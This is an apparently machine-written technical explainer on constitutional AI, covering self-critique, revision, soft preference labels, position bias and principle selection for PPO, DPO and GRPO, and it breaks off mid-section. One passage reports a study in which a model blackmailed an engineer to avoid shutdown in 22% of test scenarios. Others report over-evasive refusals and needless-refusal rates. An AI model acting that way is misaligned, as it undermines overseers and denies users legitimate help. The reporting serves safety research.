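# Using constitutional self-critique as a training signal in PPO, DPO and GRPO

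## Background: training on preferences and the idea of a constitution

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model to follow principles that its developer has written about how it should behave. A model criticises answers against these principles, rewrites them, or chooses between them, and training uses the results in place of many human labels. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the method in 2022 and called the written principles a "constitution". The method builds on two older techniques, imitating good answers and learning from comparisons between answers.

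### From imitation to comparison

Pretraining on very large datasets teaches a language model to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an introductory explainer that pretrained models can be hard to use and can produce harmful text. Developers therefore train them further, which is called fine-tuning.

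In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model to make each token of those answers more probable. The loss for one answer is the sum of −log(probability) over its tokens, so less probable tokens add more to the loss. The procedure is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the answer. The drawback is that the loss treats every answer in the dataset as an example to imitate. It gives a mediocre answer the same weight as an excellent one and cannot mark an answer as one to avoid.

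A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, most people can pick the better of two summaries faster than they can write a good one.

To turn pairs into something a model can optimise, researchers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores determines how often one answer wins. This is the Bradley-Terry model. For answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

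$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing because only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

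A preference model learns these scores from data. It is typically a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser), averaged over all pairs. If the model scores the winner 3 points higher, the loss for that pair is about 0.05; if it scores the loser 3 points higher, the loss is about 3.05. Once trained, the model can score answers that nobody has compared. This method assumes that all the comparisons reflect a single scale of quality. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates this assumption, and the learned scores will not reveal the contradiction.

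### The objective that PPO, DPO and GRPO share

With a score in hand, reinforcement learning can begin. The model under training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

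The first term is the average reward for the answers *y* that the policy π generates for prompts *x*. The second compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It can be estimated here by sampling many answers from the policy, dividing the policy's probability for each answer by the reference model's, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely give.

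The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises drift from the reference model, relative to reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each half the time, and one earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0. The policy that maximises the objective gives the better answer 73% of the time when β = 1 and 88% of the time when β = 0.5. When β = 0.1, it gives the worse answer less than once in 20,000 tries.

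Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a preference model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so its scores are unreliable if the policy's answers become too different. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The first problem is worse when a model supplies the labels, because the preference model then approximates a judge that only approximates the written principles.

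Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) pursues this objective by sampling answers and updating the policy in limited steps, using a learned estimate of expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that estimate and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to preference pairs, without sampling during training or a separate preference model.

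### What Anthropic set out to fix in 2022

When the pairs come from people, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) raised several objections to this, of which cost was perhaps the least important. Developers often keep the labels private, and even a published set reveals little about what a model is learning, because no one can read tens of thousands of judgements and summarise their combined effect. Every change of objective also meant collecting new labels. Finally, the team was planning for systems that match or exceed people at some tasks, where human labels might not be good enough.

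Another problem was that Bai and colleagues' earlier assistant had learned to be evasive, because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted a model that would still decline to help with harm but would engage with the user and explain its refusal.

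The price gap between human and AI feedback has since widened. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent.

Constitutional AI replaces human labels about harm with about ten principles in plain language and a handful of worked examples. In the supervised stage, a model already trained to be helpful answers prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke bad behaviour. It then criticises each answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it, repeating this process several times. Supervised fine-tuning on the final versions produces a new model. In the reinforcement learning stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle.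 These choices, mixed with human labels about helpfulness, train a preference model whose scores serve as the reward. Bai and colleagues named this second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

Helpfulness therefore still depended on people, both in training the starting model and in the preference data. The experiment tested only whether AI labels could replace human ones for harmlessness. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to older ones trained on human harmlessness labels. Some of that preference may come from a change in the judging criteria. The evaluators were told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the crowdworkers whose labels trained the older models had rewarded evasion.

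Bai and colleagues concede that they picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and suggest that a wider group should redevelop them. They defend the word "constitution" on the grounds that a developer can't avoid choosing some principles for a general AI system, even if the choice stays implicit in a large set of labels.

### Four things a self-critique can produce

One of the 2022 examples has a user asking for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model obligingly recommends an app. Running that answer past a principle can yield four different things:

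- a revised answer, which in this case advises against the idea and mentions the legal trouble it could bring;
- a preference label, which marks the revision (or some other answer) as better than the original, either as a plain win or as a soft label such as "better with probability 0.9";
- a numerical score, say 2 out of 10, or the share of items met on a rubric, a list of separately checked criteria;
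- the text of the critique, which identifies the fault: hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.

Revisions, win-or-loss labels, scores and critiques carry very different amounts of information. A revision specifies every token of a better answer, while a win-or-loss label carries at most one bit. A score measures how good an answer is but doesn't show what would improve it. A critique explains what is wrong but gives an optimiser no number to increase. These differences determine which training methods can use each kind of feedback.

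| Method | Revised answer | Preference label | Numerical score | Critique text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes, as the text to imitate | Only to select which answers to keep | Only to select which answers to keep | Yes, if the aim is to teach the model to write critiques |
| PPO | Not directly | Yes, through a preference model | Yes, as the reward | Not directly |
| DPO | Yes, paired with the original answer | Yes | Yes, once the scores have ranked two answers | Not directly |
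| GRPO | Not directly | Yes, through a preference model | Yes, one for each answer in the group | Not directly |

Most of the conversions in the table lose information or rely on an assumption. Ranking two answers by score discards the size of the gap, and pairing a revision with its original assumes that the revision is better. Critique text is the hardest to use, but developers have found ways. Lambert describes one that Cursor used to train its coding model, Composer 2.5. A judge looks for common bugs in the model's attempts and inserts a hint where it finds one. Training then moves the model's predictions towards those it makes when the hint is in its context.

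### Who does the judging

People use the name "constitutional AI" for two arrangements. In one, the model that writes the answers, or a frozen copy of it, judges them. In the other, a stronger model judges a weaker model's answers. The 2022 experiment began with a model criticising its own answers, but Lambert describes the judge for the preference labels as a separate language model, so even the original recipe doesn't require the writer and judge to be the same.

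Using a stronger model as the judge is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. Lambert reports that builders of open models routinely distil training data from closed commercial systems. When a small model improves this way, the obvious explanation is that it learned from the larger one. Such a result shows that the pipeline works, but it is weak evidence that a model can improve using its own judgment.

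When a model judges its own answers, the principles are the only outside information it receives. It could still improve in two ways. Recognising a bad answer can be easier than avoiding one, as with the model that recommended the wifi app and, when asked, correctly identified what was wrong with doing so. The judge's prompt also contains a principle that the writer's prompt did not. Lambert describes a closely related method called on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student, and the teacher's only advantage is a hint or a correct example in its prompt. A constitution can serve as that hint. But self-judging won't correct a fault that the model fails to recognise even with the principle in its prompt.

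As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". Random disagreements between human labellers tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but a model's systematic bias recurs across its labels, so training on more of them reinforces it. One such bias is self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own answers over those of other models. Using a different judge prevents the policy from grading its own answers, but introduces any biases the new judge has.

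### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 that is very different from the ten-odd principles of 2022. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) devote most of *Claude's Constitution*, a long document, to explaining the reasons behind the behaviour they want. They reserve fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases because they expect judgement based on explained reasons to generalise better to situations that no rule covers. The document is the final authority on the company's intentions for Claude, and other training and guidance should be consistent with it. It covers the general-access Claude models but not some models built for specialised uses.

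Anthropic states in its announcement that it uses the constitution "at various stages of the training process" and that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data. These data include material that helps the model learn and understand the constitution, conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and "rankings of possible responses". The responses can serve as targets for supervised fine-tuning. The rankings supply preference labels, and a ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs. Anthropic adds that these data can train future versions of Claude, which suggests that the judge is often an earlier model from the same family as the policy, rather than the policy itself or an unrelated teacher.

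Anthropic does not say in the announcement which algorithm uses the rankings. In 2024, the company described how it had trained character traits into Claude. Claude ranked its own responses by how well they fit its character, and Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model (quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, 2024). Human researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic has not made public whether it uses the 2026 rankings in the same way.

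The constitution's role has changed too. Lambert describes the original as a training input, a set of principles for the data pipeline to sample from, rather than a statement of how the finished model would behave. Anthropic says the new one must work as both "a statement of abstract ideals and a useful artifact for training".

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of safety training at Anthropic, gives the most concrete figures on how much this helps. The team tested models in fictional scenarios that offer an unethical route to a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical route in 22% of cases. The team then built a small dataset in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each reply under an instruction to follow the constitution, then reviewed the conversation alongside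 the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply. Fine-tuning on this dataset reduced the rate to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the revision.

Filtering training data by a model's verdicts helped much less. Kutasov and colleagues took about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios resembling the test, kept only those in which a judge confirmed good behaviour, and reduced the rate to 15%. Filtering by the score of Anthropic's preference model worked even worse, which they attribute to that model's poor calibration about right conduct in such settings. The comparison with the advice conversations isn't clean, because the two datasets differ in subject as well as in how the team made them. These experiments also relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning, though the team reports similar effects from using the same prompts in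 reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. The team lists how to ensure that those rewards are consistent with the constitution as an open problem.

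## How a model critiques and rewrites its own answers

The rewriting step that contributed most to Kutasov and colleagues' ethical-advice dataset comes from the supervised stage that Bai and colleagues designed in 2022.

### The loop, step by step

The starting model was an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it usually went along with harmful requests. Here is one pass through the loop, using the earlier wifi request as an example.

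1. The model receives a red-team prompt, which is a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour, and samples an answer. For the wifi request, this is the answer that recommends an app.
2. The pipeline draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle is a pair of instructions, one requesting a critique and the other a revision.
3. The critique instruction goes in after the answer. Here it asks for ways in which the answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model's reply is the critique.
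4. The revision instruction comes next and asks for a rewrite without any such content. The model writes it with the draft and the critique both in its context.
5. The revision takes the draft's place after the original prompt, and the loop can start again with a freshly drawn principle.

Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so they added a few worked examples of both to its context.

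Fine-tuning uses only the original prompt followed by a revision, without the critique or the principle, so the trained model learns to give the revised kind of answer straight away. The overview of the method mentions only the final revisions as training data, while the detailed description includes those from all four passes. The detailed description is probably right, since the team also compared models trained on revisions up to the first, second, third and fourth pass.

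The dataset had 182,831 red-team prompts. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model generated the rest from examples. Because fine-tuning started from a pretrained model rather than the helpful assistant, the researchers also needed examples of ordinary helpfulness. They took 135,296 human-written requests and sampled two answers to each from the helpful assistant. If they included every revision, the combined training data contained about 731,000 revised answers and 271,000 helpful ones.

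### What the revisions gained

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of revising by scoring drafts and revisions with preference models trained only on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions. Helpfulness scores fell, which is partly desirable when the request is for help with a crime. When the researchers read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content and that later ones changed little. They also warn that preference-model scores are less reliable when they are high, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

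Adding principles did not raise the harmlessness scores. The researchers expected a larger set to make the revisions more varied, but did not measure this.

Crowdworkers then compared the models in conversation and rated the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, but more harmful than an assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In 2022, imitating revisions was therefore not enough to match human feedback until the reinforcement learning stage was added.

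### Does the critique do the work?

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique step helps by having models revise their answers without it. Revisions that followed a critique scored as more harmless for small models, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large models, up to 52 billion parameters. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts.

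In one published example, some of the critiques don't fit the answers they assess. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model suggests going at a busy time and taking small items. The first revision condemns theft and mentions food banks. The second critique calls this answer perfect, but the procedure requires another revision anyway. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, although it already does. The fourth is that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, although the conversation hasn't mentioned children, and the last revision leaves the law out.

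The most likely explanation is that a large model needs little more than the draft and the revision instruction, which names the kinds of content to remove. A small model may first need to spell out what is wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much the principle matters, though, because both versions included one in the revision instruction.

Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. The ablation weakens that argument. If a large model writes much the same revision without the critique, the critique is a poor guide to why the model revised its answer as it did.

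### When a revision beats the draft

Training on revisions makes sense only if they are better than the drafts they replace. In Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, the condition is that the revision must score strictly higher than the original. For a whole dataset, it is enough that this holds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\text{revision})] > \mathbb{E}[R(\text{draft})]$$

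The answer depends on what R measures. Bai and colleagues' revisions met the condition for harmlessness and failed it for helpfulness.

Where answers are simply right or wrong, the condition breaks down into three quantities. Let *w* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *f* the share of wrong drafts that revision fixes, and *b* the share of right drafts that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

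$$w f - (1 - w)\, b$$

Revision can improve a model's answers on average, even if it often makes good ones worse, when most of the drafts are bad. The 2022 experiment was close to the ideal case because a helpful-only assistant produces mostly bad drafts in response to red-team prompts.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities for five models that revised their answers without outside feedback. The tasks included SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula and has solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. They also included multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The figures below are percentages of all questions.

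| Task and model | Right at first | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| BBEH, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 47.8 |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

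Revision improved the average score across models on every benchmark, but the gains were by far the largest on SAT, where a model can check its own work. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only when roughly two-thirds or more of the drafts are wrong.

In Codenames, a word game with many acceptable moves, the same model did worse after revising. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the clue needed replacing. Judging an answer against a principle such as "be less harmful" seems closer to Codenames than to SAT, but Stav and colleagues did not test long open-ended answers.

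*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law and the humanities. A separate model graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. After the models had revised their answers for up to five turns without guidance, their pass rates had changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, went from 29.5% to 31.3%.

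When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist, it reached 75.8%. It could make the repairs but had not known which ones to make. This is encouraging for constitutional methods, since a model can also use a principle to decide what to look for. However, the checklists revealed much more about a good answer than a general principle does, because they were written for each problem, mostly from a reference answer. When Lee and colleagues showed models half of the checklist, the models fixed those items but still struggled with the rest. A revision guided by one principle may likewise miss problems that the principle doesn't cover.

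More recent models still have this problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, allowing them to resubmit answers without learning whether they were correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks where the models could get outside feedback by running code, they reached correct solutions and kept them. On HealthBench, where a grader applies criteria designed by physicians, they tended to reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. The paper's main results hide this decline because they credit each model with its best submission. A training pipeline that always keeps the last revision would keep the worse answer in these cases.

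The smaller models in *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to financial questions, all gave worse answers after revising with only their own feedback. More rounds of revision are unlikely to help much. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance stabilizes as a model keeps correcting itself, which fits the small changes Bai and colleagues saw after the first revision.

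### Reflect: revising only when a principle fails

These results suggest checking whether an answer needs revision before revising it. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does this. The model first answers with the whole constitution in its prompt, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and a revision; otherwise, it keeps the first answer.

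The researchers chose principles that the models' earlier training was unlikely to have covered, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, judged how often answers violated a principle.

| Constitution | Model | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles | GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
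| 12 principles | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 principles | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 principles | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

The model could already see the principles when it wrote its first answers, so seeing them can't explain the gain. Bell and colleagues attribute the gain to models being better at spotting a violation in a finished answer than at avoiding one while writing. Because the critique and the revision come from a single prompt, the experiment doesn't show how much the critique contributes.

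The results for Mistral 7B also count against Srivastava and Aggarwal's claim that revision often makes answers less coherent in models below about 50 billion parameters, a threshold for which they give no source. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the smallest model gained the most from Reflect. However, small models do fail in ways that a count of violations would miss. One that was trained on its own revisions got stuck repeating emoji.

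Bell and colleagues also tried a heavier critique-and-revise procedure, adapted from an earlier method called Self-Refine. With the 12 unusual principles, one cycle cut GPT-4.1 Mini's violations to 1.8%, compared with 3.5% for Reflect, but used about twice as many tokens. With a constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model already followed well, violations rose from 0.27% to 0.60%, whereas Reflect reduced them to 0.20%. The formula above predicts this pattern when few drafts are bad. However, the last three percentages fit counts of only 4, 9 and 3 violations in 1,500 judgements.

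A lower violation rate doesn't always mean a better answer. In one example, a user asks how to cause psychological harm through online harassment, and the model's first answer already declines to help. The model rates that answer low for "appropriate gentle humor", and its revision adds a joke comparing trolls to a dinner guest who juggles knives. Bell and colleagues suspect that their judge favours answers that mention the principles explicitly. In a check with 50 people, the judge agreed with human evaluators 81% to 89% of the time on whether an answer violated a principle.

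The revisions also worked as training data. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,664 revised answers to real chatbot prompts and tested it without the constitution in its prompt. Its average rating for following the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. DPO on 1,364 pairs of first and revised answers reached only 1.70, but that run used a much lower learning-rate setting and fewer passes over the data, so the result is weak evidence about DPO in general.

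The fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than an ordinary model when the researchers put them back into the Reflect loop. Bell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the surface features of a compliant answer, such as naming the principles, so the self-rating step missed the faults in their answers. If so, repeatedly training a model on its own revisions could make its remaining faults harder for it to find.

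### Why rewriting comes before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers the policy produces. Suppose a helpful-only model gives a thoughtful refusal once in 1,000 tries. If it writes two answers to each prompt, only about 0.2% of the pairs will contain one good answer and one bad one, and the policy will learn almost nothing about the judge's preference for refusal from the other pairs. Once fine-tuning has raised the rate to 30%, 42% of pairs will contain both.

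The penalty for drifting from the reference model also holds the policy near its state after the supervised stage, because the reference is a copy taken at that point. With β = 1 and a reward advantage of 1, the best policy under the shared objective multiplies the odds of the good answer by about 2.7, which raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to only about 0.27%. With β = 0.1, the best policy would give even that rare answer a probability of about 96%, but the answer must be sampled often enough during training for its high score to affect the policy.

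Bai and colleagues say the main purpose of the supervised stage is to shift the distribution of answers so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration and less training time. They value varied revisions for the same reason, since a policy that has learned several good ways to respond gives the next stage more answers to choose from. Some later methods have the policy draft and revise during reinforcement learning, so that it can find better answers.

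## How a judgement against principles becomes a label or a score

In the reinforcement learning stage, Bai and colleagues put the judge's choice between two answers as a multiple-choice question.

### Reading a label from two probabilities

The question contains the conversation, a principle and the two answers, labelled A and B, and ends with "The answer is:". Under one of the principles, the judge has to pick the less harmful answer, choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A few worked examples come before the question because the judge was a pretrained model with no training as an assistant.

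The judge doesn't have to write a reply. The pipeline reads the log-probabilities it assigns to A and B as the next token, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the log-probabilities are −0.4 for A and −1.6 for B, the label is

$$p_A = \frac{e^{-0.4}}{e^{-0.4} + e^{-1.6}} = \frac{0.670}{0.670 + 0.202} \approx 0.77$$

The remaining 13% of the probability was on other continuations, and the rescaling discards it. The result is a soft label of 0.77 for A, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

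Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 77% chance of being better, it was right about 77% of the time. They checked the calibration on comparisons they had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

### What the preference model learns from a soft label

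To train on soft labels, the preference model needs a small change to its loss. If Δ is its score for A minus its score for B, and *p* is the label for A, the loss for the pair is

$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) \; - \; (1 - p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary loss for a win. For any other label, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is Δ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

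| Label for A | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | log 99 ≈ 4.6 |
| 1 | None: the loss keeps falling as the gap widens |

The gap of 1.2 is also the difference between the judge's two log-probabilities, −0.4 and −1.6. Soft labels therefore train the preference model to match the strength of the judge's preference as well as its direction. Rounding the labels discards the strength. If the judge gives A a probability of 55% in each of a thousand similar pairs, rounding produces a thousand wins for A, and the preference model learns to prefer A with near certainty.

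In reinforcement learning under the shared objective, a score gap of Δ multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so the size of the gap matters a great deal. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, and a gap of 4.6 multiplies them by about 10²⁰.

### Reasoning first, then clamping

Bai and colleagues also tried a judge that reasons step by step before it chooses. They used the helpful assistant as this judge because it writes better reasoning than a pretrained model. On their 438 test comparisons, reasoning made larger models significantly more accurate, but the labels were no longer usefully soft. The judge usually states which answer is better in its reasoning, so it then assigns that answer a probability close to 1 and the other a probability close to 0.

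Such a label measures the judge's confidence after one particular line of reasoning. If 70% of the arguments a judge might write favour A, a single sample gives a label near 1 seven times in ten and near 0 the other three. Averaging many samples would recover 0.7, but each sample requires another run of the judge.

The team instead clamped the labels, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Limits of 20% and 80% improved results slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% improved them further. Since nearly all the labels were extreme, the tighter limits turned almost every one into 40% or 60%. This keeps the direction of each judgement but discards its strength, which was mostly an artefact of the reasoning. It also limits the target score gap to 0.41. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers compared the clamping ranges by reading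 the answers rather than by measuring a score.

Later studies give conflicting results on whether reasoning improves the verdict itself. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human preferences on three tasks. With a basic instruction, reasoning raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on each task, for example from 76.1% to 77.5% for summaries. With detailed instructions, the gain was 0 to 0.6 points. Averaging over several sampled lines of reasoning lowered agreement, whereas Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging five.

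*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges and found that reasoning narrowed the spread of their probabilities in every setting measured. When the judges picked the better of two answers, reasoning made the three small ones more accurate, but it made GPT-4o, the strongest, more accurate on one benchmark and less accurate on the other. All four judges predate models trained to reason at length, so the result may not carry over to current ones.

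### Swapping the order of the answers

A judge's choice can also depend on which answer comes first. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) formally defines this position bias. Let P(X, Y) be the judge's probability of preferring X when X comes first. Without position bias, P(X, Y) = 1 − P(Y, X).

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the responses, and average the results. If X gets 0.77 when listed first and 0.55 when listed second, its label is 0.66. Lee and colleagues did this for every pair and found that the bias was especially common in smaller judges.

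Averaging the labels from both orders can correct which answer is preferred but make the preference too weak. Suppose that coming first adds 2 to an answer's log-odds, and that X would lead by 0.5 without that bonus, which corresponds to a label of 0.62. X then gets 0.92 in first place and 0.18 in second, for an average of 0.55. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover 0.62, but only if the bonus is the same in both orders.

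Whether the averaging comes before or after the verdict also matters. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, judge pairs of answers, with ties allowed. When they took its most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, it scored 56.7% on RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs with known winners. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before taking a verdict raised the score to 73.1%. Contradictory verdicts cancel out when combined, even though the probabilities behind them often still favour one answer.

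Position bias does the most harm when an answer's position is related to how the pipeline produced it. If two samples come from the same policy and their order is random, the bias mostly adds noise. If a pipeline compares drafts with revisions and always puts the revision second, the bias would push every label in the same direction.

### Averaging over principles

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for comparing answers and drew one at random for each label. Only the preference model averages across principles, and it does so without being given the principle behind each label. If half of the principles would give A a label of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, then over many similar pairs the preference model does best by predicting the mean, 0.6. The team found that drawing principles at random made the preference model noticeably more robust than using one principle for every label, though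 again they judged this qualitatively.

Random drawing gives every principle equal weight, which the constitution's writers may not have intended. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the method of combining principles matters. They had models infer lists of principles from datasets of human preferences, then used each list to predict preferences the models hadn't seen. One method had a judge apply the whole list at once. Another collected a separate vote for each principle and followed the majority. With the same principles, the two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

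Replacing the model that applied the principles also changed the outcome. When two different models agreed that a principle was relevant to a pair, they favoured the same answer about 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself across repeated runs about 81% of the time. Rewriting the principles to be clearer raised agreement between the two ways of combining them to 78% but barely changed agreement between models. A developer who publishes a constitution without naming the judge and the rule for combining verdicts therefore leaves out part of what determines the labels. Principles that people write with care may be less ambiguous than these inferred ones, but the study didn't test that.

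### Which principles work

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 185 individual principles from AI research and psychology, each put in the form "Choose the response that ...". Llama-3-8B, a small open model, applied every principle to 1,800 pairs of answers that people had already compared.

On average, the judge chose the same answer as people 57.8% of the time. Agreement was 62.5% for the best principle, about caring for those close to you, and 51.1% for the worst, about not forming a relationship with the user. On helpfulness data, the principle that simply asked for the better answer had the highest agreement, at 68.5%.

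Principles that named something to seek matched human choices more often than principles that named something to avoid. Positive wording raised the odds of a match by 27%, which would take a principle from a 55% match rate to about 61%. Wording a principle as a character trait instead of a behaviour lowered the odds by 5%, or roughly one percentage point. Because the judge performed close to chance, these results are weak evidence about how principles work in general. A small model may have trouble with phrases like "least unreliable" that a stronger model might handle well.

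The researchers also looked for redundancy among the 58 principles in their version of Anthropic's constitution. They mapped which principles tended to produce the same choices and kept 15. They then used ORPO, a relative of DPO, to train one model on labels from all 58 principles and another on labels from the 15.

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
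| Resisting misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Needless refusals (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

The shorter constitution did at least as well on two of the three tests. This fits the earlier finding that adding principles did not make revisions more harmless.

Kyrychenko and colleagues then asked a judge, one principle at a time, whether it preferred the trained model's answers to those of the untrained model. The trained models won about 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but only about 25% on putting humanity first. The researchers suggest that clear prohibitions are easier for a model to learn than broad ideals, even though positively worded principles had matched human choices better. But the principles differed in subject as well as wording, so either could be the cause. Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained models won only about 46% of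 comparisons, so by this measure training on the constitution left them slightly worse at following it. One likely reason is that the training pairs used unrevised answers from an existing dataset, so the models learned to imitate whichever of those answers won.

### From one rating to a rubric

A preference label compares two answers, but some training methods need a score for each answer on its own. The simplest way to get one is to ask for a rating. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate answers from 1 to 10 and used the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability of each:

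$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

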